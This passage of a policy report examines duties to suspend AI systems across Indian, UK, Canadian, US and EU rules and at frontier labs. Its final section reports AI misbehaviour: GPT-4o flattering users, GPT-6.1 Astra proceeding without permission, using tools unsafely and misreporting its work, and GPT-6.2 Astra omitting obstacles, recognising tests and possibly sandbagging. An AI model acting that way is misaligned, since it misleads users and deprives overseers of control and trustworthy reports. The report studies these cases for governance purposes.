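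The tested fallback may be the hardest of these suggestions to maintain. If the invented bank gave all 5,000 monthly applications to an agent, it would need twelve trained underwriters to replace the agent for a month. A bank that adopted the agent to save on underwriters is unlikely to keep twelve of them, so it would have to arrange outside staff or accept in advance that it would turn most applicants away during a suspension.

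## India, the United Kingdom and Canada: regulators on restricting and stopping models

In June 2026, two months after the American agencies loosened their guidance, India's central bank proposed that every institution it regulates have a way to switch off its AI models. The final guidance, issued on 3 December, keeps the kill switch but sets no common standard for it. The British and Canadian rules focus more on what a bank should do when a model's performance falls below a threshold.

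### What the Indian draft asked for

The Reserve Bank of India's earlier draft, *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit* (August 2024), covered only models used in lending. It would have taken effect within three months of its issue and given lenders six months to validate their existing models. By 2026 institutions were using models, including AI, in many more of their decisions, according to the bank's *RBI invites public comments on the draft 'Guidance on Regulatory Principles'* (2026).

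The Reserve Bank of India's new draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) covered models ranging from advanced AI systems to a spreadsheet that sets loan prices. It applied to institutions as different as State Bank of India and rural cooperative banks.

The draft lists "override, suspension, or deactivation mechanisms, including kill-switch arrangements" among the ways to reduce risk through human oversight of AI models. Business Today reported that banks would have to be able to use these mechanisms "instantly", but the draft does not specify how quickly they must act.

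A switch that works in one minute and a change request that the IT department completes in four days could both count as deactivation mechanisms, but the difference matters a great deal to a lender that approves loans automatically. Suppose the lender approves 600 loans an hour around the clock, averaging 20,000 rupees each. After someone decides to stop the model, about ten more loans would go out with the one-minute switch, compared with 57,600, worth about 1.15 billion rupees, with the four-day change request.

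Under another part of the draft, lenders should test how AI models behave with abnormal inputs, under stress, and when someone tries to manipulate them. They should also check that similar inputs don't produce widely different outputs, and monitor for distribution shift. The draft sets no pass mark for any of these robustness tests and doesn't link them to the kill switch.

### A capability to stop and a duty to stop

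A lender may be able to switch a model off at will without having a duty to do so, which arises only when a rule requires it under stated conditions. Being able to stop a model takes working controls and a fallback, and a duty to stop it also requires a test, a threshold and somebody who must act on the result.

Under the Reserve Bank of India's draft, lenders should be able to switch a model off, but their duty to act is much looser. If a model's assessed risk exceeds the lender's risk appetite (the amount of risk its board has agreed to accept), the lender should report to the board's risk committee and take "timely action", such as strengthening controls, restricting the model's use, repairing it or decommissioning it. A lender whose fraud model fails an adversarial test could therefore decide that the risk is still within its appetite and do nothing, or add monitoring and leave the model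 on.

One sentence in the draft goes further and would bar lenders from using any model that harms consumers. Taken literally, this would ban every credit model, since each one rejects some people who would have repaid. To use this rule to decide when to suspend a model, a lender first needs to decide how much harm, to how many people, is unacceptable.

Regulators have good reason not to impose the same trigger on every firm. If every rural lender had to suspend its credit model when the population stability index, a measure of distribution shift, passed 0.25, a failed monsoon could change farmers' incomes across a region and force most lenders to suspend their models in the same month. Some of those models might still be judging borrowers correctly, but farmers would lose quick credit when they needed it most.

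In a Hindustan Times opinion piece on the draft, Amit Das and Suryadip Ghoshal, executives of the credit analytics company Think360.ai, call a widely used cut-off for this kind of index an industry convention that can't separate safe models from unsafe ones. They would look for several warning signs together, such as unexpected approval rates, a model that gets worse at ranking good borrowers above bad ones, and experienced underwriters who increasingly disagree with it.

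Combining signals can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose three signals have independent errors, and each appears for 80% of unfit models and 10% of fit ones.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Unfit models caught | Fit models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen signal | 80% | 10% |
| At least two of the three | 90% | 3% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of the three signals is better on both counts than requiring one, but requiring all three misses almost half the unfit models. The actual gain would be smaller because real signals in lending overlap. For example, a change in applicants affects both the scores and the approval rate.

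Das and Ghoshal also ask who should prevail when validators want to restrict a model and the business wants to keep lending. Under the draft, the people overseeing AI models should be able to challenge, override or escalate, but the draft doesn't settle that dispute. Das and Ghoshal want each lender to settle it beforehand, with stages running from closer monitoring to tighter limits to suspension. This seems the best way to turn the ability to intervene into a duty. A regulator could require every lender to write down its own trigger, decision-maker and fallback without imposing a common threshold.

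### What the final guidance kept

Comments on the Reserve Bank of India's draft guidance closed on 24 July. The Data Security Council of India, an industry body, welcomed the draft in its *Brief on RBI's Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026). Ajay Sirikonda, a partner at EY India quoted in Business Standard, thought the rules would speed up most uses of AI by removing uncertainty, but would be harder to put into practice than to understand.

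The Reserve Bank loosened several provisions in response to practical objections. The table combines the draft text with Mint's reporting on the final guidance and that of Kumari (2026), in *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards*.

| | Draft, June 2026 | Final guidance, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch for AI models | Listed among the means of human oversight | Kept, with no uniform standard |
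| Approval of high-risk models | The board's risk committee | A senior management committee |
| Use before validation | Validation comes first, though lenders may approve exceptions | Allowed in exceptional circumstances, with controls and approvals |
| Simple rule-based systems | Covered if they materially affect decisions | Outside the definition of a model |
| Records of retired models | At least ten years | Each lender sets its own policy |

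According to Mint, some respondents suggested that the Reserve Bank prescribe uniform standards for kill switches, human oversight, validation and contracts with suppliers. It declined, saying the guidance sets broad expectations and gives institutions flexibility in how to meet them. It gave a similar reason for not setting a timetable.

This is a reasonable answer on design, because a small cooperative bank with one purchased model doesn't need the same switch as a national lender with hundreds. It is less convincing on timing. Mint reports that lenders must be able to shut AI models down and that the flexibility doesn't extend to customer safeguards, but a lender without a switch can say it is still deciding when to apply the guidance. The Reserve Bank could have set a deadline for large lenders' riskiest models and left the rest to proportionality.

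Moving approval from the board's committee to senior managers could speed up decisions, since managers usually meet more often. It also brings the decision closer to people whose results depend on lending. If the same committee decides on suspensions, it should include someone from risk management who can stop a model without a majority vote.

Das and Ghoshal suggest a conservative set of fixed rules as one possible replacement for a suspended model. Such rules may now fall outside the narrower definition of a model, so they could get less scrutiny than the model they replace. Lenders should still apply suitable controls to rule-based tools that are material to their business. But a fallback may not look material until it takes over every decision, so lenders should judge its materiality by the role it would then have.

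The draft also told lenders to include fallbacks in their continuity plans for models that fail, become unavailable or get worse. Its examples were manual work, a substitute model and other backup arrangements. Das and Ghoshal add that a fallback has to cope with real lending volumes, or staff will come under pressure to restore a model they no longer trust. They expect borrowers with little credit history to suffer first if a lender returns to manual underwriting. The harm to those borrowers belongs in C, the cost of suspending a fit model in the first section's rule, although the lender may not count it.

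### Models the bank can't inspect

Many lenders buy models from suppliers who won't disclose how the models work. In its draft, the Reserve Bank of India told lenders to validate these models themselves, even if the supplier provided certificates, and to obtain enough documentation to do so. It also said lenders should take measures such as limiting an AI model's use if the supplier disclosed too little.

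Kumari reports that the final guidance allows lenders with limited access to a model's workings to validate it in other ways. They can compare its outputs with preset benchmarks, check past predictions against what happened, and assess whether the outputs are stable and robust. A robustness test may therefore supply much of the evidence about a purchased model, while for a model built in-house it adds to a review of the design and data.

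A lender can run such a test without seeing inside the model. It could resubmit 2,000 old applications with each income raised by 5% and nothing else changed. Some rejections should become approvals. If 60 approvals become rejections instead, the supplier should explain the result, because a higher income should rarely make a borrower look riskier. The test can't show why the decisions changed or whether changing something else, such as the address, would expose a worse fault.

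The supplier may also update the model without telling the lender, a risk the draft mentions for AI models. The lender can check for this by submitting the same 500 applications every week. If the model normally returns identical scores for identical inputs and 40 scores change, somebody has changed the model or the data it draws on. The lender can then stop using the model, but if the supplier holds the only copy of the previous version, the lender can't roll back to it and needs a fallback that the supplier doesn't control.

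The draft expected contracts to include audit rights and arrangements for continuity and exit. Mint reports that the final version lets lenders adjust their contractual requirements when information about a model isn't available, although they remain accountable for the results. Such adjustments may be unavoidable for a small bank that buys from a large technology company. But a bank needs the right to stop using a model at short notice more when it knows little about the model, and a supplier can grant that right without revealing confidential information.

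A guarantee can weaken a lender's reasons to use its right to suspend a failing model. In India, a lending partner often agrees to cover the first losses on the loans it brings in. Suppose the partner covers losses up to 5% of the portfolio, and a failing model raises losses from 2% to 4%. The lender loses nothing, so it has little financial reason to suspend the model, even though more borrowers are taking on debts they can't repay. Das and Ghoshal warn lenders not to treat such guarantees as a substitute for governance.

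### Thresholds and exceptions in Britain and Canada

The British rules come from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. The last of its five principles covers model risk mitigants, the measures a bank takes when a model performs badly. These include adjusting the model's output and restricting its use when performance falls below approved thresholds.

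This links a failed test to a consequence more directly than the Indian draft does. But the bank sets the thresholds and chooses the restriction, so it has no duty to switch the model off.

Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline takes effect in May 2027 and applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks. It addresses monitoring thresholds and contingency plans, and treats decommissioning as a stage of a model's life that needs its own procedures.

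| | India | United Kingdom (SS1/23) | Canada (E-23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts action | Risk above the lender's own appetite (draft) | Performance below thresholds the bank approved | Results outside the institution's monitoring thresholds |
| Who has authority | Senior managers approve high-risk models; the draft names nobody to stop them | A named senior manager is responsible for the framework as a whole | The institution assigns the roles |
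| Fallback | Part of continuity planning (draft) | More emphasis on adjusting or restricting the model | Contingency planning |
| Exceptions | Need approval and extra controls | Temporary, and reported to senior management | Handled under the institution's own framework |
| Suppliers' models | Other tests where access is limited; the lender stays accountable | Held to the bank's own standards, with its own monitoring of results | Managed under the same framework as other models |

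Exceptions may be the weak point of the British approach. A bank can keep using a model that performs below its threshold if it treats this as a temporary exception. A 90-day exception renewed three times keeps the model running for almost a year. A bank can make renewal harder by requiring more senior approval each time and by reporting how long each model has been below its threshold.

Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, consider overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop. This fits the British practice of making a named senior manager responsible. That manager then has a reason to insist on good tests and fallbacks before launch, but the bank's staff on duty still need the authority and the means to switch the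 model off.

International banks may have to combine these approaches. Mint reports that foreign banks in India may rely on their group's model risk policy if it is at least as strict as the Indian guidance, but their local managers remain accountable. A British bank whose policy follows SS1/23 would probably have to add a way of shutting down AI models. It would also have to let its managers in India shut them down without waiting for London, because it is still night there when Indian branches open.

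## Legal duties to stop using a failing system: United States agencies and the EU AI Act

Bank regulators mostly let each bank decide when to stop using a failing model. US government policy for its own agencies and the European Union's AI Act go further, because both can require an organisation to stop using a system. A failed robustness test alone doesn't trigger either duty. The American duty depends mainly on whether the agency has put the required safeguards in place, and the European one on whether the system breaches the Act or puts people's safety or rights at risk.

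### The American rule

The American policy is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Russell Vought issued it on 3 April 2025 as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. It applies to "high-impact" uses, in which an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to services. It presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, decisions on benefits, identifying criminal suspects and screening job applicants. An official who disagrees must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer.

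Before deploying a high-impact system, the agency must test it under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment. Someone who didn't work on the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. If the supplier won't share the model, the agency can query it and check the answers. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it for unexpected problems, including changes in the data or the conditions of use. It must also train staff, provide human oversight and offer appeals where appropriate. The memorandum sets no pass mark for the tests.

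A United States agency may have to stop using an AI system for two reasons. If a high-impact use lacks a required safeguard, such as testing, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality", even if the system is accurate. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. Separately, if a system isn't performing at an appropriate level, the agency must have a plan to discontinue it until the problem is fixed, and must stop using it permanently if it can't adequately reduce the risk. The agency decides what level is appropriate, so it can keep using a system that tests showed to be fragile if it considers the performance acceptable.

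The Chief AI Officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. But the memorandum also gives the Chief AI Officer the job of promoting AI within the agency, which is a poor incentive for someone who decides on waivers.

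Small, short pilots are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, and national security systems aren't covered. The memorandum gives the public no rights, so a person harmed by a non-compliant system can't rely on the memorandum to have the system switched off.

### What agencies did at the deadline

Federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in service lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

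For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and compared their old and new inventories.

| Agency | Stopped or taken out of service | No longer classed as high-impact | Still incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Four uses | None reported | None reported; 90 uses remained in service |
| Labor | Any that fell short (no number given) | None reported | None, according to the agency |
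| NASA | Any that fell short (no number given) | None reported | Independent review and monitoring plan for its one high-impact use |
| State | One pilot | None reported | No information on appeals for two uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | None reported | One use | Some safeguards for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | None reported | Two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant | None reported |

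Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update. The only waiver FedScoop describes was at the Department of Energy, for a document search tool that didn't need one because the department had classed it as not high-impact.

Published figures show that agencies stopped or withdrew five uses, plus an unknown number at Labor and NASA. None of these agencies said that a failed test was the reason. The inventories don't show whether it was, because the form in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) records whether an agency tested a system but not the result, and has no field for why a use ended. Agencies also stop using AI for unrelated reasons. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports that Small Business Administration officials told auditors that all 21 uses on an internal list had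 been decommissioned, paused or never deployed by March 2025, before the memorandum was issued.

Reclassification was more common. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, about one for every four they classed as high-impact. Brookings matched entries across two years and found that 32 uses had lost their higher-risk label and eight had gained one. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Agencies usually removed the label on the grounds that the output wasn't a "principal basis" for a decision.

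Some of these decisions were probably right, since a general writing assistant rarely decides anything. But Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it plays any part. The Department of Health and Human Services classed only two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact, compared with 59% at Veterans Affairs, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'*

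Auditors have since found systems that stayed in service without the safeguards. The Treasury's inspector general examined five high-impact systems that help the IRS select its workload. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that two had no impact assessment and four had no records of data-quality testing. The IRS agreed to complete the assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline to stop using any system without one. The Department of Agriculture's inspector general found that the department had also missed the deadline, and that its inventory relied on self-reporting and couldn't be verified, according to MeriTalk's *USDA AI Systems Lack Key Cybersecurity Controls, OIG Finds*.

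### Looser readings since April

The memorandum appears not to have changed. The September 2026 order that introduced the term "super intelligence" doesn't require agencies to reissue earlier documents, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026).

However, agencies have adjusted how they apply it. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised that software which summarises applications is generally not high-impact if an official independently reads the underlying documents and bases the decision on them. If the official merely approves the output, the use is high-impact. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that agencies must document these judgements. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on how carefully busy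 officials read, which agencies can only learn by checking.

The Department of Homeland Security went further in September by letting its Chief AI Officer waive any requirement of the department's AI directive, including its list of prohibited uses, as long as the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, objects in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that these waivers need no independent review or public notice and never expire. M-25-21 is government-wide policy, so its conditions should still apply when the officer waives one of its safeguards. The same section of the directive lets the officer order that uses that break the rules be retired, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

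### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act covers companies as well as public bodies. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Most of the duties below concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers.

| Article | Who acts | When | What they must or may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Provider | Throughout the system's life | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
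| 72 | Provider | After sale | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance |
| 20 | Provider | It has reason to consider that the system breaches the Act | Immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate |
| 26 | Deployer | It has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk | Suspend use, and inform the provider or distributor and the authority |
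| 79 | National authority | It finds that a system presenting such a risk breaches the Act | Order correction, withdrawal or recall, normally within 15 working days at most |
| 93 | European Commission | A general-purpose model breaches its rules or raises serious concerns about systemic risk | Request changes, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |

Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in itself and its surroundings, and must resist attacks such as altered inputs and poisoned training data. The provider can use a backup or fail-safe plan to help achieve this. Withdrawal under Article 20 stops further supply of the system, while recall takes it back from existing users or disables it.

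The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A system already on the market by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are separate and began in August 2026.

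One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards turning Article 15 and the neighbouring articles into procedures a provider can follow. They missed the original deadline of April 2025, and in October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to try to have the main standards available by the end of 2026. A provider that follows a standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers, but only once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

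A general standard is unlikely to set a single pass mark for software as different as a credit model and an exam marker, so providers will probably still choose most of their own measures and thresholds. They must state in the instructions for use what accuracy and robustness users can expect, which gives deployers something to test against but also gives cautious providers a reason to promise little.

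### A recruitment system fails a shift test

In this invented example, a Dutch logistics company in 2028 screens job applications with purchased software, and its recruiters read only those it shortlists. The company opens a depot near the German border, and the share of applicants with foreign qualifications rises from 5% to 40%. This change exceeds the limit in the company's monthly test for shifts in applicant data.

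The company doesn't yet legally have to suspend the software, because the test shows that the software is receiving different applications but not that it treats anyone unfairly. The company does have to monitor the software under Article 26, so it investigates. Recruiters read a random sample of recent applications and pick out the suitable candidates without seeing the software's decisions.

| | Suitable candidates | Rejected by the software | Share rejected | 95% interval |
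|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch qualifications | 100 | 8 | 8% | 4% to 15% |
| Foreign qualifications | 80 | 24 | 30% | 21% to 41% |

The gap is too large to plausibly be due to sampling error. People with foreign qualifications are more likely to be of foreign origin, so the software may be discriminating indirectly, which would put a fundamental right at risk. Article 26 requires only that the company have reason to consider that the risk may exist, not that it prove discrimination. The company must suspend the software and tell the provider and the Dutch authority without undue delay. Recruiters then read every application themselves.

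The company might prefer to suspend the software only for applicants with foreign qualifications. Article 26 refers to suspending use of "that system" and doesn't mention partial suspension, so it is safer to stop using the software entirely until the provider responds.

The provider now has reason to consider that the software breaches Article 15. It has to investigate and act immediately, but it can choose whether to repair the software, for example, or to revise the instructions to exclude foreign qualifications and warn its other customers. If it does too little, the authority can evaluate the software and order stronger measures, using the company's sample, the software's logs and the provider's own test records as evidence.

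If the software had instead wrongly rejected 20% of suitable candidates in both groups, the company would have much less reason to think that anyone's fundamental rights were at risk, and probably wouldn't have to suspend its use. A court could disagree, since Article 26 doesn't say how serious an error has to be. Either way, the provider might be in breach if it had promised better accuracy.

If an American federal agency used the same software, the use would be high-impact under the August hiring advice, because the software would reject people whose applications no official had read. If the agency had all the safeguards in place, it would have to reduce the risk after the failed test. It would have to suspend the software only if it judged the performance inadequate.

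### Whether a duty to stop discourages testing

A duty that depends on what an organisation knows can make ignorance cheaper. Suppose a provider believes there is a 10% chance that its software is unfit. A test that would certainly reveal the fault costs €20,000, and withdrawing the software would cost €500,000. The expected cost of testing is

€20,000 + 0.1 × €500,000 = €70,000

A provider that doesn't test pays for withdrawal only if an authority finds the fault, but then it also pays a fine. For testing to be the cheaper choice, the fine has to exceed €6.5 million if authorities find one unfit system in ten, or €900,000 if they find half. This calculation leaves out lawsuits and lost customers, which also favour testing. The maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

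Both sets of rules counter this incentive by requiring testing. An authority can ask a provider for its test records and penalise it for having none, without first finding a fault. Under M-25-21, agencies must stop using a high-impact system that has not been tested. This requirement seems to have had some effect, since Veterans Affairs added information on safeguards for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses around the deadline.

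An agency can avoid this remedy by reclassifying a use, because a use that isn't high-impact needs neither the tests nor the switch-off. The timing of the changes at the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency suggests avoidance, since they came just as the label began to trigger these requirements. But it doesn't prove avoidance, because the deadline also gave agencies a reason to check their labels carefully for the first time.

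The evidence on record-keeping is similar. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that IRS staff told auditors they had checked their data, but managers "did not prioritize documenting" or standardising the checks. Missing records make it harder to show that a system should have been stopped, but an overworked team would also leave gaps without meaning to avoid a shutdown. No published audit has compared testing before and after a duty to stop took effect.

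Lighter treatment for organisations that report their own failures would reduce their incentive to avoid discovering them. American environmental regulators already waive or reduce part of the penalty for companies that find a violation through their own audits, disclose it promptly and correct it. The AI Act lets authorities consider self-reporting when they set a fine, but it doesn't guarantee a reduction. The most direct remedy for reclassification would be a second opinion from outside the agency before a presumed high-impact use loses that label.

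## Frontier models withdrawn or withheld after tests: GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra

Laboratories that build the most capable general-purpose models still decide largely for themselves when to withdraw or withhold one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users, although it had passed its tests. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly on some of its tests and was due for release the following month. People, rather than an automatic rule, made both decisions.

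### The update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company reviewed the GPT-4o update. It ran the model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as maths and coding, and experts talked to it. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their reactions with those of other users. Some safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to block a launch.

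None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Test scores generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called this "the wrong call".

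The user trial was a weak check because it shared a bias with the training. OpenAI had added a reward for responses that got a thumbs-up, which can favour agreeable answers, and thumbs-up ratings were also among the measures it used in A/B tests. Flattery could raise the model's score in the trial even though it made the model worse. The company had also tested many of the changes separately before combining them. Each had looked beneficial, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

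Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks the biggest mistake was to let automated tests and user trials overrule the experts. Experts who look for problems usually find some, so their vague doubts would make a poor automatic trigger, but those doubts can justify a delay. Suppose one update in 20 is seriously flawed, and testers doubt 80% of flawed updates and 30% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would doubt 40 flawed and 285 sound ones, so a doubted update has a 12% chance of being flawed. Under the first section's rule, holding back every doubted update is worthwhile if H, the harm avoided by stopping a flawed one, is more than about seven times C, the harm done by stopping a sound one. C here is a week or two of extra testing while the old version stays in service. H could be very large, because 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according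 to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI started rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was encouraging users' anger, doubts and impulsive actions as well as flattering them. That night they reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

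An automatic rollback like Meta's would probably not have helped. The new version wasn't crashing or returning errors, and if the trigger had been based on user ratings, the flattery might have raised them. OpenAI did have a good fallback, since the previous version had been serving the same users only days earlier.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its deployment tests and treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or expert judgement, even when user trials looked good. This gives testers' doubts more weight, but somebody still has to decide when a doubt is serious enough to block a launch.

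### The model that fell short

GPT-6.1 Astra was an agent model that could work through complex tasks with less human help. OpenAI intended it for ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. On 28 September 2026, a day before its annual developer conference, the company announced that it had shelved the model's October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press.

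According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, in internal tests the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. One improvement was that it was less likely to become "lazy" when a task got difficult. These results may be connected, because a model that works past obstacles is more useful but may also work past limits on what it is allowed to do. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Jain as saying that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

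That bar is hard to judge from outside. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but doesn't name them. None of these reports gives a score or a pass mark, says whether OpenAI set the pass mark before it saw the results, or names the person who made the final decision.

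OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some idea of the tests, although it covers GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the same line. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.) Its alignment tests include whether the model respects warnings, avoids deceiving users, and passes up a planted opportunity to cheat on a difficult hacking problem. OpenAI published the addendum on 26 October, four weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so it had not stopped work on the whole 6.1 line.

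Customers lost no existing service when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because they still had the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI lost revenue and suffered some embarrassment before its conference, but it had a replacement ready 50 days later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

The replacement makes the earlier decision harder to interpret. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card as finding that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model may still be far more honest than the shelved one, because the quoted comparison is with GPT-6 Astra.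 But without scores for the shelved and new models on the same test, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI repaired the fault or accepted more of it.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good alignment score may be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use, as emissions results were for diesel cars that detected the tests. Such a model could also hide a dangerous ability by doing badly on purpose. Thezvi suspects this happened in the biology tests, where OpenAI's own results showed little progress but an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. The disagreement is a good reason to test again, but it doesn't prove the model did badly on purpose, since the two groups may have measured different skills.

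### What laboratory frameworks do with a test result

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, whereas the tests in laboratories' safety frameworks mostly measure how much harm a model could do in the wrong hands or out of control. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as an internal policy that sets precautions according to a model's risks. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to advance AI research), and it has two thresholds, High and Critical.

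A model that crosses one of these thresholds needs stronger safeguards, but OpenAI can still release it. In the framework's 2025 version, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development as well.

OpenAI applied the Critical threshold cautiously in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore expanded its tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. This resembles the strict mode in ease.ml/ci, which treats an "unknown" result as a failure. The company later decided the model met the threshold and released it in September with added protections. According to OpenAI, these included stricter isolation, monitoring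 of everything the model did (including its written reasoning), and an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use.

GPT-6.2 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for both biology and self-improvement. It was the first model rated High for self-improvement that OpenAI released to customers. The company thus withheld a model that misreported its work, then released another that, by its own rating, would be highly dangerous without safeguards. The two decisions are consistent if the safeguards are good enough, so testing the safeguards is at least as important as testing capability.

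Those are often robustness tests. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model do something its safeguards forbid, so testing resistance to jailbreaks is a form of adversarial attack. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resisted them significantly better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long sessions. Testers found that resistance had fallen in GPT-6.2. OpenAI disclosed the decline, adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse, and went ahead with the release. According to thezvi, the adjustment repaired only part of the damage. Disclosing and repairing a small decline without blocking the release is reasonable, but the framework leaves the developer to judge what counts as small.

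### Why pledges to pause are hard to keep

A laboratory can be worse off pausing alone than continuing, even if it would like everyone to pause. Suppose two laboratories are level. If one continues while the other pauses, it takes customers worth 4 units from the other. Each laboratory that continues also creates a risk of accidents that reduces both laboratories' payoffs by 3 units. The table shows what one laboratory gains or loses.

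| | The other pauses | The other continues |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0 | −7 |
| It continues | +1 | −6 |

Each laboratory does better by one unit if it continues, whatever the other does. Both therefore continue and lose 6, although both would prefer a joint pause, in which neither loses anything. The result changes if one laboratory has a long lead and would lose customers worth only 1 unit by pausing while its rival continued. It would then lose 4 in total by pausing and 6 by continuing, so it should pause.

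Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

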